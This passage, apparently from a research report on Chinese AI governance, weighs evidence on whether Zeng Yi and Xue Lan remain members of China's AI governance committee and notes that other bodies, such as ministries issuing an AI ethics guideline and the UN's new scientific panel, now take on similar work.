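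BrainCog gives end dates for some of Zeng's posts, including two World Economic Forum councils and a Cambridge advisory board. Someone has therefore updated parts of the list, which makes the entry "2019-" for the governance committee slightly stronger evidence that he is still a member. Even if he is, the committee may not have met for years.

Recent public appearances give little indication of who is still on the committee. On 30 April 2026 Xue and Zeng spoke at a meeting on AI risks, which Senator Bernie Sanders chaired at the United States Capitol. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) introduces both by their posts at other institutions. Asked what China was doing about AI risks, Xue mentioned a set of "governance principles", probably those of 2019, but not the committee. Pekingnology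 (2026) introduces him by his university posts in a July interview. Hosts usually choose titles that their audience will recognise, so the omissions are not evidence that he has stepped down.

There are clearer signs that other bodies now do similar work. Yao (2026) reports in *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* that the industry ministry and nine other departments issued a trial guideline on reviewing the ethics of AI technology. The governance committee itself had published the country's AI ethics norms in 2021. The UN has also turned to other Chinese experts for its new scientific panel. Fudan University's *UN Unveils 40 Candidates for the International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) names Song Haitao and Wang Jian as the Chinese candidates, neither of whom was among the seven members New America listed in 2019.
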